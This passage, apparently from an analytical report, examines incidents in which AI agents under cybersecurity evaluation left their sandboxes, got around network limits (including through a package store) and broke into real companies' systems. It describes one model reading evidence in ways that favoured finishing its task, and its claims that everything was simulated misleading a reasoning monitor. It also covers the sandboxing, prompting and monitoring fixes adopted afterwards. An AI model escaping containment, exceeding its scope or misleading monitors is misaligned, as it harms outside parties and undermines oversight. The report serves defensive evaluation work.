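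The cases differ in how careless the testers were. OpenAI had evidence in May and June that agents were getting around its network limits, and its staff let the June run continue. Anthropic and Irregular had no such alert, but someone could have checked in minutes whether a supposedly sealed machine could open an outside webpage. AISI knew internet access was open and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

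In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the original run. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on at much the same rate. It gave up on the real registry only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways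 that favoured finishing the task. The replays cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions, but they make a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation a poor excuse for the model's actions.

In its statement, Meta pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration, while Irregular blames human oversight and the internet controls. Irregular also argues that the duplicate-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in. Irregular may be right about the models' abilities, but weak protections don't mean the website's owner consented to an attack. Irregular's argument also doesn't explain why one model stopped and another continued.

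Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making repairs but does not admit legal liability. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and says that good containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits.

There are reasonable arguments for holding either side responsible. The company that builds the test network can best check its connections, while the developer knows most about how its model behaves without safeguards and decides who may use it that way. Small audit firms could not pay for everything, but developers who had to might refuse to give auditors models without safeguards.

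The fairest rule is probably to let the company that suffered the break-in claim from either Dunmore or its auditor, since it cannot tell which of them made the mistake. The two could then divide the cost under their contract. For example, the auditor might pay if it left a connection open, and Dunmore might pay if its model got past a barrier that both had checked.

### What changed, and the cost in realism

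Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. It later restarted them under new rules, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation;
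- let the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves its scope.

Anthropic wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, as this one did, the model has no rule to follow.

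Written limits help, but their effect fades as the model takes more steps. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. Newer models behave better but still need a barrier. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

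OpenAI removed the package store from the research environment and restricted outgoing connections. Its responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building live monitoring. Because somebody may register a matching website after the first check, Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before every run.

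Anthropic went further in October and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

Sealed tests are less realistic because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that scenarios without internet access lose much of their value. An agent in a sealed network can't look up a flaw that someone published yesterday, download a missing tool or open an account. If it fails, the auditor may not know whether the model lacks the ability or only lacked access to something it needed, and could declare a dangerous model safe. Other evaluations depend on live websites. Testers can save copies of webpages, but forms on those copies can't send data or receive a response.

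A tester could provide a limited substitute for internet access, such as an internal copy of selected tools and websites. OpenAI's package store was one such substitute, and OpenAI's agents used it to get out of the sandbox. Each added service makes a test more realistic but also gives the model another possible way out, so the tester has to protect and monitor that service as carefully as the sandbox.

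Outside testers can still ask Anthropic for internet access case by case. Anthropic decides with them whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. The condition is sensible, although some monitors may not meet it. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The model insisted that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking monitors did reliably catch such behaviour.

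### Why incident reports cannot give a rate of harm

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, though the two count different events.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each organisation tested and counted. AISI ran variants of a hard challenge with open internet access and counted attempts that failed. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and its total included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. Four of its six runs hit the same company, so the number of runs differs from the number of victims. Neither figure distinguishes a minor intrusion from the loss of a customer database.

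The counts are also minimums. Anthropic missed one incident in its first search, and affected companies can't report intrusions they never noticed. Disclosures clustered between July and October partly because developers had started looking, so the cluster doesn't show that such incidents suddenly became more common.

There isn't enough data to calculate how often ordinary scans cause accidents. NIST describes ping sweeps that set a robot arm moving and ruined a batch of wafers, but nobody knows how many sweeps of similar networks caused no trouble, or how many accidents the owners didn't disclose. To estimate a rate for AI tests, auditors would have to publish the number of runs, how many had a working outside connection, how many someone reviewed, and what they counted as leaving the scope. They would need to include tests in which nothing went wrong.
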